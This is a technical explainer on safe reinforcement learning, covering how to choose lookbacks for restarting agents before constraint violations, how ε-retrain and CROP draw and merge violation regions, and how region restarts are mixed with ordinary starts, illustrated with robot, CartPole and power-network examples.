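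On CartPole, König and colleagues use a lookback of 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds. They chose it from 2, 6, 10 and 14 in a random search over 25 configurations, using policies excluded from the final evaluation. The search varied several settings together, so it gives little evidence of how much worse 6 or 14 would have been.

On MountainCarContinuous, a version of MountainCar in which the policy chooses how hard to push, the lookback is the full 200 steps. The constraint is to reach a goal in time, so the car fails only when time runs out, and the mistake could have come at any earlier step. Restarting ten steps before the deadline would be too late if the car were still near the valley floor, because it could no longer reach the goal. When a pole falls, by contrast, it passes 12 degrees at a particular step, and the decisions that mattered usually came shortly before.

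König and colleagues set the lookback to the whole horizon because the first few actions have a large effect on whether the car arrives. All the restart regions then lie within the range of ordinary starting states, so the method only changes which of those states the agent practises from most.

Reversing the dynamics requires a model that can run backwards. This is impossible if, for example, a collision stops the robot, because many different earlier speeds lead to the same final state. A program that collects violations during training can store the recent states instead.

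### Longer lookbacks in robotics

*SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores recent states in this way to train a four-legged robot to cross cluttered rooms. The program keeps the robot's states, including its pose and velocities, from the last 100 control steps, or two seconds. After a collision that ends an episode, it usually restarts the robot from about two seconds earlier. At the top commanded speed of 1.7 m/s, the robot covers 3.4 m in that time, slightly more than the 3 m range of its laser scanner, so it can practise the whole approach to the obstacle as well as the final turn.

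In the most crowded test rooms, the trained robot collided in 5% of trials, compared with 8% for a version trained without these restarts. This result supports restarting before collisions, but it does not test whether two seconds before is the best point to restart from.

Other methods spread the restarts over a range of lookbacks. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements, which are divided into one-second segments. The chance of starting in a segment depends on the failure rates of that segment and the ones after it, with later segments counting less. Suppose the robot fails in only one segment, and the calculation looks two segments ahead, with each counting a fifth less than the one before. Then 41% of these restarts would begin in the segment where the robot fails, 33% in the one before it and 26% in the one before that.

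Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, works on the same task and spreads each failure over the second in which it happened and the ten before it. In one test, Chen directed 10% of restarts to the ten seconds before a floor roll and stand-up that the robot kept getting wrong. The robot then had no failures in 256 runs across six checkpoints. Without the change, its failure rate at the last three of those checkpoints was 19%, 3.9% and 2.3%. The test used only one training seed.

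These lookbacks are much longer than VESPA's ten steps, partly because the robot restarts in a pose from the recording and not from its own failed attempt. The recorded pose for the moment just before the fall contains none of the errors that caused the fall, so the robot needs several seconds to build them up again.

### Finding the last recoverable state

Few tasks have a stopping-distance formula, but if the simulator can return to stored states, a backup policy can serve instead. For the robot, this policy is full braking.

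1. Restore the state one step before the violation and run the backup policy.
2. If it also breaks the constraint, go back another step and try again.
3. Stop at the first state from which it succeeds.

*SimPT* (2026) uses a similar procedure to collect examples for training robot control models. It saves a snapshot at each stage of a task and, after a failure, lets an expert program try to finish the task from the most advanced stage. If the expert fails, it tries again from an earlier snapshot, and finally from the initial state.

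In a deterministic simulator, a successful backup run proves that the state was recoverable. If the run fails, a different policy might still have avoided the violation. For example, a robot that could not stop in time might have been able to swerve. The test can therefore make the lookback longer than necessary, but not too short.

Bisection can make the search faster. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) notes that once an agent enters an irreversible state, all its later states are irreversible too. A failed episode therefore crosses from recoverable to unrecoverable only once, and seven tests are enough to find the crossing among 100 stored states. The result can be a few steps off if the backup policy is imperfect.

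*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) looks for these crossings without a backup policy. It defines a boundary state as one that is still recoverable but has at least one action that can lead to an unrecoverable state. The search program plays the video game Super Mario Bros. depth-first. It tries an action, continues until Mario dies, then goes back one state and tries another. Once every action from a state has failed, it goes back further. When it completes the level, the boundary states are those on the successful path where it had to abandon a branch.

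If actions have random effects, the search must try each action repeatedly. It takes 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome with probability 0.1. Tappler and colleagues' search took only a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took days on a cluster. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the search can take a lot of computation on harder tasks and may find no boundary states at all. The boundary states also lie on the search program's path, which may be far from the places where the agent fails. To apply the method to a logged violation, one would have to start the search from the states just before that violation.

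When Tappler and colleagues started trained agents at the boundary states, the safest agent failed in 10% of tests and the least safe in about 38%. They also started agents slightly before and after each boundary state, which revealed failures that the boundary states alone had missed. All these starts lay on the successful path, because any agent would fail from a state where failure is unavoidable.

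A safety critic, a learned estimate of future violations, can also locate the crossing, provided it estimates the right quantity. A critic that predicts what the current policy will do may rate the whole failed episode as dangerous, back to its first state. Choosing a lookback requires an estimate for the best possible policy. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes such a value:

V*(s) = the smallest value, over all policies, of the largest h reached from state s

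Here h is positive when a state breaks the constraint. If a state's value V* is zero or less, some policy can stay safe from there. If h is minus the robot's distance to the wall, V* at full speed is +0.2 at 0.8 m and −0.2 at 1.2 m. The program could go back through the stored states until the value turns negative. Since the critic is learned, its errors matter most near zero, where a small error moves the point at which the value changes sign by several steps.

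Restarting exactly at the crossing is usually too hard because only a near-perfect response succeeds. From 1.2 m, the robot must brake at an average of 1.67 m/s², close to its maximum of 2 m/s². From 1.6 m, eight steps before impact, it needs only 1.25 m/s², so an agent that is still exploring is more likely to succeed. For a coasting robot, drawing the lookback at random from six to ten steps would include both distances.

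### Signs of a poor choice in the logs

When the lookback is too short, nearly every restart fails within a few steps, even as the agent improves elsewhere. Early in training, restarts from recoverable states can fail just as often because the agent has not yet learned the right response. Running the backup policy from the restart states can show whether the violation is still avoidable.

*X-WBC* (2026), which trains a single controller for several humanoid robots, drops starting points from which the policy almost always fails. It removes a motion segment once at least 98% of attempts have failed, but only after at least 96 attempts, repeated hits on the segment's sampling limit and a 500-iteration warm-up. If the policy succeeded from a segment one time in ten, the chance of seeing that failure rate in 96 attempts would be only about 1 in 2,000. For violation regions, restarting from further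 back is usually better than removing the region, because the agent did break the constraint there.

Lost states, from which the agent can no longer avoid a violation, waste more training if the program favours regions with high failure rates. Chen shows that once the agent has learned everything else, restarts chosen by failure rate all go to the segments it cannot learn. A simple geometric test can prevent some of this waste. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) ends a vehicle's episode as soon as its goal lies behind it, because the rest of the drive would add little useful training data. The equivalent for the braking robot is to reject any start state whose distance to the wall is no more than the stopping distance, v²/2a.

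When the lookback is too long, restarts fail about as rarely as ordinary starts. Ten steps before impact, the coasting robot is 2 m from the wall, which is within its ordinary range of 2 to 20 m. A low failure rate can also mean that the agent has learned to avoid the hazard. To tell the difference, the designer can run the older policy that caused the violation from the same restart region. If the older policy fails often and the new one does not, the agent has improved. If neither fails often, the lookback is probably too long.

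The share of restarts that begin in a difficult stretch of motion can overstate how much the agent practises it. In one of Chen's runs, 15.6% of restarts began in such a stretch, but only 10.3% of the states the robot visited were in it, mostly because episodes continued past it.

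## Drawing regions and merging similar ones

After the lookback picks out a state, the training program draws a box around it and can restart the agent from anywhere inside, which gives the agent more varied starting situations. If the agent always restarted from the exact same state, it might learn a response that works only there. ε-retrain and CROP draw and merge their boxes in similar ways, but CROP's merging rule is looser.

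### From one state to a box

In ε-retrain, every new interval has the same width, ω. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has seven features, using a width of 0.05. One step before the robot hits an obstacle, its state produces this box:

| Feature | Interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.95 to 1 | Nothing near on one side |
| x₁ | 0.03 to 0.08 | Obstacle very close, ahead and to that side |
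| x₂ | above 0, up to 0.05 | Obstacle directly ahead |
| x₃ | 0.03 to 0.08 | Obstacle very close, ahead and to the other side |
| x₄ | 0.95 to 1 | Nothing near on the other side |
| x₅, x₆ | 0.95 to 1 | Distance and heading of the goal |

The meanings come from the CROP paper, which has almost the same example. The middle interval excludes zero, presumably because a reading of zero would mean the robot is touching the obstacle.

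CROP turns a reading of x into the interval from x − ω to x. It pairs each box with the action that caused the accident, so two accidents from the same place but with different actions stay separate. ε-retrain does not store the action, because a restart needs only a state and the agent can then learn which actions work there.

The hand-written example property in the CROP paper differs from the ε-retrain box only in its goal features, which can take any value from −1 to 1. The engineers who wrote it allowed the full range because driving into an obstacle is a mistake wherever the goal is. A program cannot infer this from a single accident, so ε-retrain's box covers only one small range of goal positions.

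### Which way the box extends

Marzari and colleagues call ε-retrain's box a "bubble" around the state but do not specify where in each interval the observed value lies. Their example, an interval from 0.95 to 1, fits CROP's convention, which would give exactly that interval for a laser reading at its maximum of 1. An interval centred on 1 would be cut off at the maximum, leaving it half as wide.

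CROP's convention makes sense for a rule about distances, because if driving forward from 0.05 causes a collision, driving forward from 0.03 will too. When used for restarts, however, it starts the agent closer to the obstacle than it was in the recorded state, and so closer to the point where it can no longer stop.

The braking robot from the earlier sections was recorded 1.2 m from the wall at 2.0 m/s. If the box is 0.3 m wide in distance and 0.1 m/s wide in speed, CROP's convention makes it cover 0.9 to 1.2 m and 1.9 to 2.0 m/s. The robot can't stop in time from about 17% of the states in this box, even with full braking. If the distance interval is centred on the recorded value instead, it runs from 1.05 to 1.35 m, and the robot can stop from anywhere in the box.

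Unlike distances to obstacles, speeds become more dangerous as they increase. In ε-retrain's HalfCheetah task, a simulated two-legged runner must not exceed 3.2096 m/s. If the recorded speed is 3.206 m/s and the interval is 0.01 m/s wide, an interval ending at the recorded speed contains only permitted speeds. An interval centred on it would run from 3.201 to 3.211 m/s, so some restarts would begin with the runner already over the limit. When the designer knows which direction is dangerous, it is safest to extend each interval in the opposite direction, which is upwards for distances to obstacles and downwards for speeds.

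### How wide to draw it

The ε-retrain experiments used smaller widths than the example's 0.05: 0.01 for HalfCheetah and Hopper (a one-legged runner), 0.025 for the navigation robot and 0 for the power network. Marzari and colleagues based the navigation width on the precision of the simulated laser and chose the width for the running tasks by searching over a few candidate values. They don't publish results for the values they rejected, so how much the width matters is unknown.

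The sensor's precision is a reasonable minimum width for the box. The robot may be unable to distinguish readings closer together than that, so a narrower box would gain little.

Giving a region any width above zero assumes that the states around an accident are also prone to accidents. Marzari and colleagues list this assumption among the method's limitations. When it is true, one accident provides information about many states. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) criticise ordinary cost signals because each one marks a single interaction as unsafe and carries no information about the neighbouring states, so the agent has to learn about each of them separately.

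The assumption is plausible for the braking robot, whose stopping distance changes smoothly with its speed. It is less plausible for a robot at the edge of a doorway, where moving a few centimetres sideways can avoid a collision. The ε-retrain paper does not rely on the assumption for power networks, which it describes as highly non-linear, and sets ω to 0 there so that each new region is a single point.

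A designer can check the assumption by running the policy that caused the accident from a few dozen states in the new box. If the policy fails from the recorded state but from almost none of the others, the box is too wide. If it fails from nearly all of them, the box could probably be wider, provided the states are still recoverable.

### Readings that cannot occur together

A box lets every feature vary independently, but the features of a real state often depend on one another. For example, the braking robot might have a second sensor that measures the distance to a wall behind it, in a corridor where the two readings always add up to 10 m. The recorded state has readings of 1.2 m in front and 8.8 m behind. With CROP's convention and a width of 0.1 m, the box covers 1.1 to 1.2 m in front and 8.7 to 8.8 m behind. The recorded state is the only point in this box whose readings add up to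 10 m. A centred box would contain more possible states, but they would all lie on one diagonal line, and a point drawn at random from the box would almost surely miss that line.

The navigation robot has this problem on a larger scale. If the obstacles are fixed, three numbers giving the robot's position and heading determine all its laser readings. The box varies each reading independently, so nearly all the combinations in it match no place in the building. For a running robot, joint angles that are each reasonable may together put a foot below the floor. In a power network, generation has to equal consumption plus losses, so changing only one generator's output within the box gives a state that cannot exist. This is another reason to store exact states for power networks.

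The effect of impossible points depends on how the program uses the box. CROP uses its boxes to calculate a penalty, and for that it needs only the policy's choice of action at each sampled point. Impossible points distort the penalty but don't stop the program. A restart needs a complete state that can really occur, so a program that samples readings from a box must find a real configuration that roughly matches them.

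Sensor readings can also miss an obstacle. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), who also study robot navigation, consider obstacles hidden between two laser beams. Two situations can then have identical readings even though the robot would hit something in only one of them. A box of sensor readings, however narrow, cannot separate the two, but a box of positions can.

VESPA's regions have fewer impossible points because they describe the full state of the simulator and come from tracing its dynamics. In CartPole, for instance, the four features can take almost any combination of values within their ranges.

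### When two regions count as similar

For each feature, ε-retrain compares the interval from l to u in one region with the interval from l′ to u′ in the other. The distance between them is

d = max( |l − l′|, |u − u′| )

which is the larger of the differences between their lower ends and between their upper ends. Two regions are similar if this distance is at most the merging threshold β in every feature. ε-retrain then replaces them with the smallest box that covers both, whose interval in each feature runs from min(l, l′) to max(u, u′).

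Marzari and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.03 and chose 0.03. The table shows one feature of the navigation robot across four accidents, with ω = 0.025. All the other features match closely enough to allow a merge.

| New interval | Existing region | Lower ends differ by | Upper ends differ by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.100, 0.125] | None | – | – | Becomes a region |
| [0.120, 0.145] | [0.100, 0.125] | 0.020 | 0.020 | Merges into [0.100, 0.145] |
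| [0.125, 0.150] | [0.100, 0.145] | 0.025 | 0.005 | Merges into [0.100, 0.150] |
| [0.140, 0.165] | [0.100, 0.150] | 0.040 | 0.015 | Stays apart |

The last interval overlaps the existing region but doesn't merge with it, because their lower ends are too far apart. It would have merged with [0.120, 0.145] if that interval had still been a separate region.

The outcome therefore depends on the order of the accidents. If [0.120, 0.145] comes first and [0.140, 0.165] second, they merge into [0.120, 0.165]. The interval [0.125, 0.150] then fits inside that region, and only [0.100, 0.125] stays separate. Both orders produce two regions, but with different contents.

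The rule applies to each feature separately and does not add up the differences. Two new regions that differ by 0.03 in all 22 features of the navigation robot will merge, although the straight-line distance between them is √22 × 0.03, or about 0.14. Two regions that differ only in one feature, by 0.04, will not merge, even though they are closer together.

The published pseudocode leaves two details to the programmer. It adds the merged region to the collection but does not remove the old one. If the old region stays, the collection would grow by one region at every violation, and merging would save no space. The pseudocode also does not specify which region to choose when a new box is similar to several. Choosing the closest reduces the influence of the order but cannot eliminate it.

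### How large a merged region can become

Because both ends must match, no interval in a region can become wider than ω + β, as long as every merge adds a newly drawn box of width ω.

To see why, suppose the existing interval runs from l to u and is no wider than ω + β, and the new interval runs from a to a + ω. Each end of the merged interval is an end of one of these two intervals.

- If both ends come from the new interval, the width is ω.
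- If the lower end comes from the old interval and the upper end from the new one, the width is ω + (a − l). The rule requires a − l to be at most β.
- If the lower end comes from the new interval and the upper end from the old one, the width is ω + (u − a − ω). The rule requires the part in brackets, the difference between the upper ends, to be at most β.
- If both ends come from the old interval, it has not grown.

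Since the region began with width ω, it stays within the limit no matter how many boxes are merged into it. For the navigation robot, the limit is 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055, or 2.2 times the original width.

That is a modest increase in one feature, but the volume of a box is the product of all its widths, so with 22 features the volume can grow by a factor of 2.2²², about 34 million. The increase can be even larger for the running robots, whose initial boxes are narrower. The table uses β = 0.03 throughout, the only value that Marzari and colleagues list as their final choice.

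| Task | Features | ω | Widest merged interval | Largest growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 17 million times |
| HalfCheetah | 18 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 69 billion times |
| Navigation | 22 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 34 million times |
| Power network | 18 | 0 | 0.03 | From a single point to a box |

A single merge can cause all of this growth. Suppose the navigation robot has two accidents whose boxes differ by 0.03 in every feature. Each box is 0.025 wide, so the two do not touch, but they still count as similar. If the program draws restart states uniformly from the covering box, only about one in 17 million will come from either of the original boxes. Even if the two boxes differ by only 0.01 in every feature, the covering box has about 1,600 times the volume of each.

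The problem may be less serious than these numbers make it look. Every state in the merged region is within 0.055 of each recorded state in every feature. If the laser has a range of 4 m, scaled to 0–1, that is at most 22 cm per reading. If the risk of an accident changes smoothly with the readings, the states between two accidents are probably dangerous too, and practising there is useful. Otherwise, the agent may hardly ever practise near the accidents that produced the region.

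One remedy is to keep a list of the recorded states with each region. To restart, the program picks one state from the list and varies each feature by no more than ω. Merging still groups the accidents, but the program no longer draws most of its restart states from the empty space between them.

In the power network, a nonzero β could undo the choice of ω. Marzari and colleagues set ω to 0 there because they were not confident that neighbouring states were also dangerous. If their threshold of β = 0.03 applied there too, two points that differed by up to 0.03 in every feature would still merge into a box, and the box would include neighbouring states that they wanted to leave out. Keeping only exact states requires β = 0 as well, so that only duplicates merge.

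The width limit also fails if the program merges two regions that have both already grown. For example, [0.100, 0.155] and [0.130, 0.185] each have the maximum width of 0.055. Their ends differ by 0.03, so they count as similar, and merging them produces a region 0.085 wide. Merging that region with another of the same width could add 0.03 more. ε-retrain's pseudocode avoids this by comparing only newly drawn boxes with the collection. A programmer who adds a clean-up step that merges old regions should set a maximum width directly.

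### CROP's looser rule

CROP compares the gap between two intervals. The gap is zero if they overlap or touch, and otherwise it is the distance from the end of one to the start of the next. Two boxes for the same action are dissimilar if, in at least one feature, both of these conditions hold:

- One or both intervals lie inside ψ, a range of values that the designer considers dangerous.
- The gap between the intervals is greater than β.

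Otherwise CROP merges them into the smallest box that covers both, as ε-retrain does. Marzari and colleagues give a ψ of 0 to 0.09 for laser readings and set β to 0.1, which they found a good compromise between the number of properties and the information each provides. In one of their examples, two robots would both crash by driving forward, but only one also has an obstacle close to its first laser beam. The gap in that reading is 0.86, so the boxes stay separate.

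Because only the gap between regions matters, a region can grow through a chain of merges. The earlier intervals show this if we ignore ψ for now and keep β = 0.03. The region [0.100, 0.150] overlaps [0.140, 0.165], so they merge into [0.100, 0.165]. An accident at [0.190, 0.215] is only 0.025 from the end of this region, so it extends the region to [0.100, 0.215]. Another interval could then start as far away as 0.245 and still be merged.

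Each merge can widen a region by up to β + ω. With CROP's threshold of 0.1 and an initial width of 0.025, eight merges can stretch a region across a feature's whole range from 0 to 1. Under ε-retrain's rule, merging stops early because a wide region no longer matches a narrow new box at both ends.

The condition about ψ lets CROP ignore differences that are irrelevant to the accident. In the merged property that Marzari and colleagues show, the two readings of nearby obstacles have narrow intervals, from 0 to 0.06 and from 0 to 0.07, while another reading has a wide one, from 0.25 to 0.7. With an obstacle directly ahead, it makes little difference whether something else is a quarter or two thirds of the laser's range away, so treating the two accidents as one kind is sensible. ε-retrain would treat most such accidents as separate kinds.

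But the same condition can stop protecting the feature that matters. Suppose a region has a laser interval of [0.050, 0.075], inside ψ. A new interval at [0.100, 0.125] is only 0.025 away, so the region grows to [0.050, 0.125] and no longer fits inside ψ. If the next accident has a reading of [0.800, 0.825], neither interval lies inside ψ, so the rule does not check the gap. If the other features allow the merge, the region becomes [0.050, 0.825], which runs from an obstacle almost touching the robot to one far away. Checking whether an interval overlaps ψ, instead of whether it fits inside, would prevent this.

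CROP's pseudocode also needs interpretation. It compares a new box only with stored boxes that contain the new state. Two boxes that share a state have no gap in any feature, so the similarity rule could never reject a merge. The example with the gap of 0.86 makes sense only if the program compares other boxes too. The step that stores a new box is also inside a loop over the stored boxes, so it would never run when the collection is empty. A working version has to add the new box whenever it finds no similar one.

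### Features that should not count equally

With a single ω and a single β, a difference of 0.03 counts equally in every feature, so the effect of both parameters depends on the units. The braking robot's distance ranges up to 20 m and its speed up to 2 m/s, so a width of 0.1 covers 0.5% of the distance range and 5% of the speed range.

Scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, as Corsi and colleagues do with their inputs, makes the widths equal as shares of the range but not equally important. With ω = 0.025, the robot's box would be 0.5 m wide in distance and 0.05 m/s wide in speed. Under CROP's convention, a box drawn from the recorded state at 1.2 m and 2.0 m/s would begin 0.7 m from the wall, and the robot could not stop in time from more than half of the states in it.

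A separate width for each feature solves this. Each width can be based on how much the feature can change in a single step. For the robot, that is 0.2 m at full speed and 0.2 m/s under full braking. Half of each change gives widths of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, which match the box from 1.2 to 1.3 m and 1.9 to 2.0 m/s in the outline of the method.

Angles need care because they wrap around. Headings of 179° and −179° are 2° apart, but if the program scales headings to the range −1 to 1, their values differ by 1.99. ε-retrain would never merge two accidents on opposite sides of the 180° boundary. CROP might merge them, and the box covering both would then include almost every heading. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine removes the jump.

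A feature can prevent a merge even if it is irrelevant to the accident. In the navigation task, the goal appears in a new random place each time. If the goal's distance and heading are each uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that two goals differ by at most 0.03 in both is about 1 in 290. If the robot hit the same corner from the same direction a hundred times, ε-retrain would still store most of those collisions as separate regions.

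Leaving the goal out of the comparison would merge these regions. The program could then choose a new goal at each restart, as the engineers' handwritten property implies. But the goal may help cause the collision, for example if the robot cuts the corner only when the goal is behind it. Many restarts with other goals would then be easy, and a wide threshold for the goal would be better than ignoring it.

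### How many regions to keep

ε-retrain keeps at most 500 regions, a limit that Marzari and colleagues chose from 250, 500 and 1,000. Memory is not the reason to keep it low. Five hundred regions with two ends for each of 22 features take up 22,000 numbers, and comparing a new box with all of them is quick.

A more important reason to merge similar regions is that the agent needs many attempts around the same state, and each new region leaves fewer restarts for the others. In the navigation task, a training epoch has 20,000 steps, or 40 episodes of 500 steps each. If half of the episodes start in violation regions and there are 500 equally likely regions, the agent returns to any given region about once every 25 epochs. With 20 regions, it would return about once per epoch.

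Without merging, the collection can also fill up quickly. The cost limit in this task is 20 collision steps per episode. An agent that just meets this limit produces 800 violations in an epoch and would fill 500 places after 25 episodes.

The ε-retrain paper does not specify what to do when the collection is full. Refusing new regions would be the worst choice, because the agent would keep practising the mistakes of its earliest policy. Dropping the oldest region is simple and suits a changing policy, but the region for a rare failure is lost after 500 newer ones are added. It is better to drop regions where the current policy no longer fails, although checking them requires extra runs.

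CROP avoids this problem by emptying its collection of regions at the start of every episode. Marzari and colleagues chose this because the collection grew too much in places where accidents were common. Emptying it also limits chains of merges to a single episode. This would not work for a restart method, which needs the regions after the episode has ended.

Merging also changes how much practice the robot gets with each kind of accident. Suppose it has hit one corner 90 times and a door frame 10 times. If every accident has its own region and all regions are equally likely, 90% of the restarts from regions will be at the corner. If each kind of accident merges into a single region, half will be at the corner and half at the door frame. Marzari and colleagues give two advantages of merging, a smaller collection of regions and this even sampling across different violations. Even sampling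 gives the robot more practice with rare failures but less with the most common one.

VESPA also draws each region with equal probability, regardless of volume. It never merges neighbouring boxes, so a failure that the policy's decision boundaries split into 50 boxes can receive 50 times as many restarts as a failure contained in one box.

The log can help reveal a poor merging threshold β. If the number of regions rises almost as fast as the number of violations, either β is too small or a feature such as the goal position is blocking merges. Counting the merges that each feature alone has prevented will identify the blocking feature. If one region absorbs most new violations and its intervals cover much of the features' ranges, either β is too large or the merging rule allows chains.

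### Clustering all the regions at once

CROP and ε-retrain have to decide what to do with each box as it arrives, but a program that already has all its regions can compare them first. Corsi and colleagues do this in verification-guided shielding, which protects a policy after training. A shield is a separate program that checks a running policy's actions and overrides the dangerous ones. Checking every action takes a lot of computation, so they first use verification to find the regions where the policy may be unsafe and turn the shield on only there.

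In Particle World, one of the navigation tasks, this produced about 60,000 unsafe regions. Searching through that many at every step would use up part of the time saved, so agglomerative clustering is used to reduce the number. It starts with every region as its own group, then repeatedly joins the two closest groups until it reaches a stopping point.

Applied to the four intervals from the earlier example, with ε-retrain's distance and a threshold of 0.03, the procedure works as follows.

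1. The closest pair is [0.120, 0.145] and [0.125, 0.150], at a distance of 0.005. They become [0.120, 0.150].
2. The closest interval to this group is [0.140, 0.165], at a distance of 0.020. The group becomes [0.120, 0.165].
3. The remaining interval, [0.100, 0.125], is at a distance of 0.040, so it stays apart.

Apart from ties, the order of the accidents has no influence, because the distances alone determine what merges next.

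A cluster usually covers some safe states along with the unsafe ones. This is acceptable for a shield because the clusters still contain every unsafe state, which the safety guarantee requires. The only drawback is that the shield is sometimes on when the policy does not need it.

Restart regions should be tighter than shielding regions. Extra states take up practice time, and the agent may be unable to recover from some of them, while leaving out a few dangerous states only means the agent doesn't practise there. A program can therefore leave an outlying accident on its own when including it would greatly enlarge a cluster.

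The simplest way to cluster 60,000 regions requires calculating 1.8 billion pairwise distances. Clustering ε-retrain's 500 regions requires only 124,750, so a training program could regroup all of them after every epoch. It would have to keep the original boxes and set a maximum width, because merging groups that have already grown removes the limit of ω + β.

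## Mixing region restarts with ordinary starts

Once the training program has a collection of violation regions, it must choose before each episode between a region and an ordinary start. ε-retrain and VESPA both choose at random:

1. With probability 1 − ε, or if there are no regions yet, draw an ordinary start.
2. Otherwise pick one of the N regions, each with probability 1/N.
3. Draw a state from that region, set the simulator to it and begin the episode.

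The resulting restart distribution is

μ(s) = (1 − ε) ρ(s) + (ε ÷ N) × [u₁(s) + … + u_N(s)]

where ρ is the ordinary restart distribution and uᵢ is the uniform distribution over region i. With ε = 0.5 and 20 regions, half of the episodes begin at ordinary starts and each region receives 2.5% of them.

### Why keep ordinary starts

Ordinary starts reveal violations that are not yet in the collection. They also keep the agent practicing the rest of its task, which it could otherwise forget.

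Training a policy only on recoveries from failures can make it much worse from ordinary starts. In an imitation learning experiment, *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected failures of a simulated robot arm, had a human operator take over from them, and trained the robot's policy to copy the operator's recoveries. Training on recoveries alone raised the share of new failures the policy recovered from, on the easier difficulty levels, from 22% to 52%, but its success rate from ordinary starts fell from 44% to 14%. When half of the training data came from ordinary demonstrations, the policy recovered from 45% of the failures and succeeded from 28% of ordinary starts.

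Forgetting explains only part of the drop. The policy had also copied the operator's slower movements and often ran out of time. Under a stricter time limit, the mixed data helped very little.

### How ε changes during training

VESPA keeps the mixing probability at 0.5 throughout. ε-retrain starts at 1 and lowers it in a straight line to a minimum. If x is the fraction of training completed, d the fraction at which the decline ends and m the minimum, then

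ε(x) = max( 1 − (1 − m) x/d, m )

Marzari and colleagues got the best results with d = 0.75 and m = 0.5. In their navigation task, with 40 episodes per epoch, these settings give the following numbers.

| Training completed | ε | Region starts per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 40 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 33 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 27 |
| 75% to 100% | 0.50 | 20 |

ε averages 0.75 over the first three quarters of training and 0.5 over the last quarter, so about 69% of all episodes start in regions (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69).

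Marzari and colleagues argue that ε should decay towards 0, so that training does not get stuck with a poor restart distribution and the underlying algorithm keeps its convergence properties. With their best settings, however, half of the episodes still start in regions when training ends. Their search also included minimums of 0 and 0.25, and declines that ended after 25% or 50% of training. Across all combinations, the average share of region starts ranged from 12.5% to 69%. The best settings had the largest minimum and the longest decline they tried, so an even higher share might have worked better.

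A high initial ε can be a problem when violations are rare. After the first violation the collection holds one region, and with ε close to 1 nearly every episode starts there until another violation occurs. *RedirectMimic* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to follow recorded movements with some parts replaced, avoids a similar problem by making the share of special starts proportional to the size of the pool they come from, up to a cap. For violation regions, the rule could be ε = min(0.5, 0.01N), where N is the number of regions. Each region would then receive 1% of starts until there were 50 regions, after which they would divide half of the starts between them.

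The actual share of region starts can also fall below the set share. *Where It Breaks* (2026) trains an agent to play Pac-Man and requests failure restarts for 80% of episodes, but it uses a normal start whenever it has no suitable saved state. A program that rejects an impossible state from a region should draw again from the same region, because otherwise the agent will practise least in the regions that are hardest to restore. Logging the actual share makes any shortfall visible.

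### How long a restarted episode should last

Restarts can make up a much larger share of episodes than of training steps. Tavakoli and colleagues fixed their share of steps at 10%. On two simulated running tasks, they stopped restarted episodes after 10 steps, while ordinary episodes could last 1,000. If every ordinary episode runs its full length, reaching 10% takes about 11 restarts for each ordinary start, so 92% of episodes are restarts.

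VESPA runs each restarted episode to the end of the period that must be verified as safe, which on CartPole is 200 steps from an ordinary start. König and colleagues' initial policies passed verification for 64 steps on average. With a lookback of 10, a violation at step 65 gives a restart at step 55, leaving 145 steps to run. If there is one restart for each ordinary start and no episode fails early, restarts supply 145 ÷ 345, or 42%, of the training steps.

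Ending the episode there matches the safety requirement, but the agent doesn't practice any later steps. König and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason their CartPole policies earned lower returns after fine-tuning, since they measured returns over 500 steps.

When a program cuts an episode short, it should add an estimate of the rewards and costs still to come. In PPO, this estimate comes from the critic, a second network that predicts the return from each state. Suppose the braking robot restarts 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the program stops the episode after five steps. A robot that coasts is then 0.2 m from the wall and has not yet violated the constraint. If the program treats the cut as a real ending, coasting looks as safe as braking. Letting restarted episodes run long enough for the violation to happen is better than relying on the estimate, because the critic may be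 least accurate in these states.

### How often the agent returns to a region

With N regions and E episodes per epoch, the agent starts from a given region once every N ÷ (εE) epochs on average. For 500 regions and ε = 0.5, this gives the 25 epochs found earlier. If the policy fails from one in five of that region's states, the agent will encounter the failure only about once every 125 epochs.

Random selection makes the visits uneven. After 25 epochs the program has made 500 region restarts, but the chance that it has never picked a given region is (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰, or 37%, so about 184 of the 500 regions will not have been visited. After 100 epochs, about nine will still be unvisited. Shuffling the list of regions and working through it before shuffling again gives every region one visit per 25 epochs without adding restarts.

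Shortening the restarted episodes helps more, because an episode in the navigation task lasts 500 steps, most of them probably far from the obstacle that defined the region. If half of each epoch's 20,000 steps went to 50-step restarts, the program could make 200 restarts per epoch and return to each region every 2.5 epochs.

ε-retrain has no step that removes a region once the agent has learned to handle it, so solved regions also use up restarts. If the policy no longer fails in 400 of the 500 regions, only four of the 20 region restarts in an epoch go to the other 100. Removing the solved regions would shorten the gap between visits to each remaining region from 25 epochs to five.

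Deleting solved regions is risky because later training may bring an old failure back. One compromise is to keep them and give them a tenth of the region restarts. In this example, the agent would return to each unsolved region about every 5.6 epochs and to each solved one every 200. VESPA does not need this compromise because its verifier can find an old failure that returns.

### Which regions to favour

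Equal weights are only one option. Suppose a robot has three regions:

- A corner, with a volume of 1 (in arbitrary units), 80 logged collisions and a current failure rate of 2%.
- A door frame, with a volume of 4, 15 logged collisions and a failure rate of 8%.
- A table leg, with a volume of 5, 5 logged collisions and a failure rate of 30%.

The weighting rule determines how the region restarts divide between them.

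| Region | Equal weight | By volume | By logged collisions | By current failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 33% | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| Door frame | 33% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Table leg | 33% | 50% | 5% | 75% |

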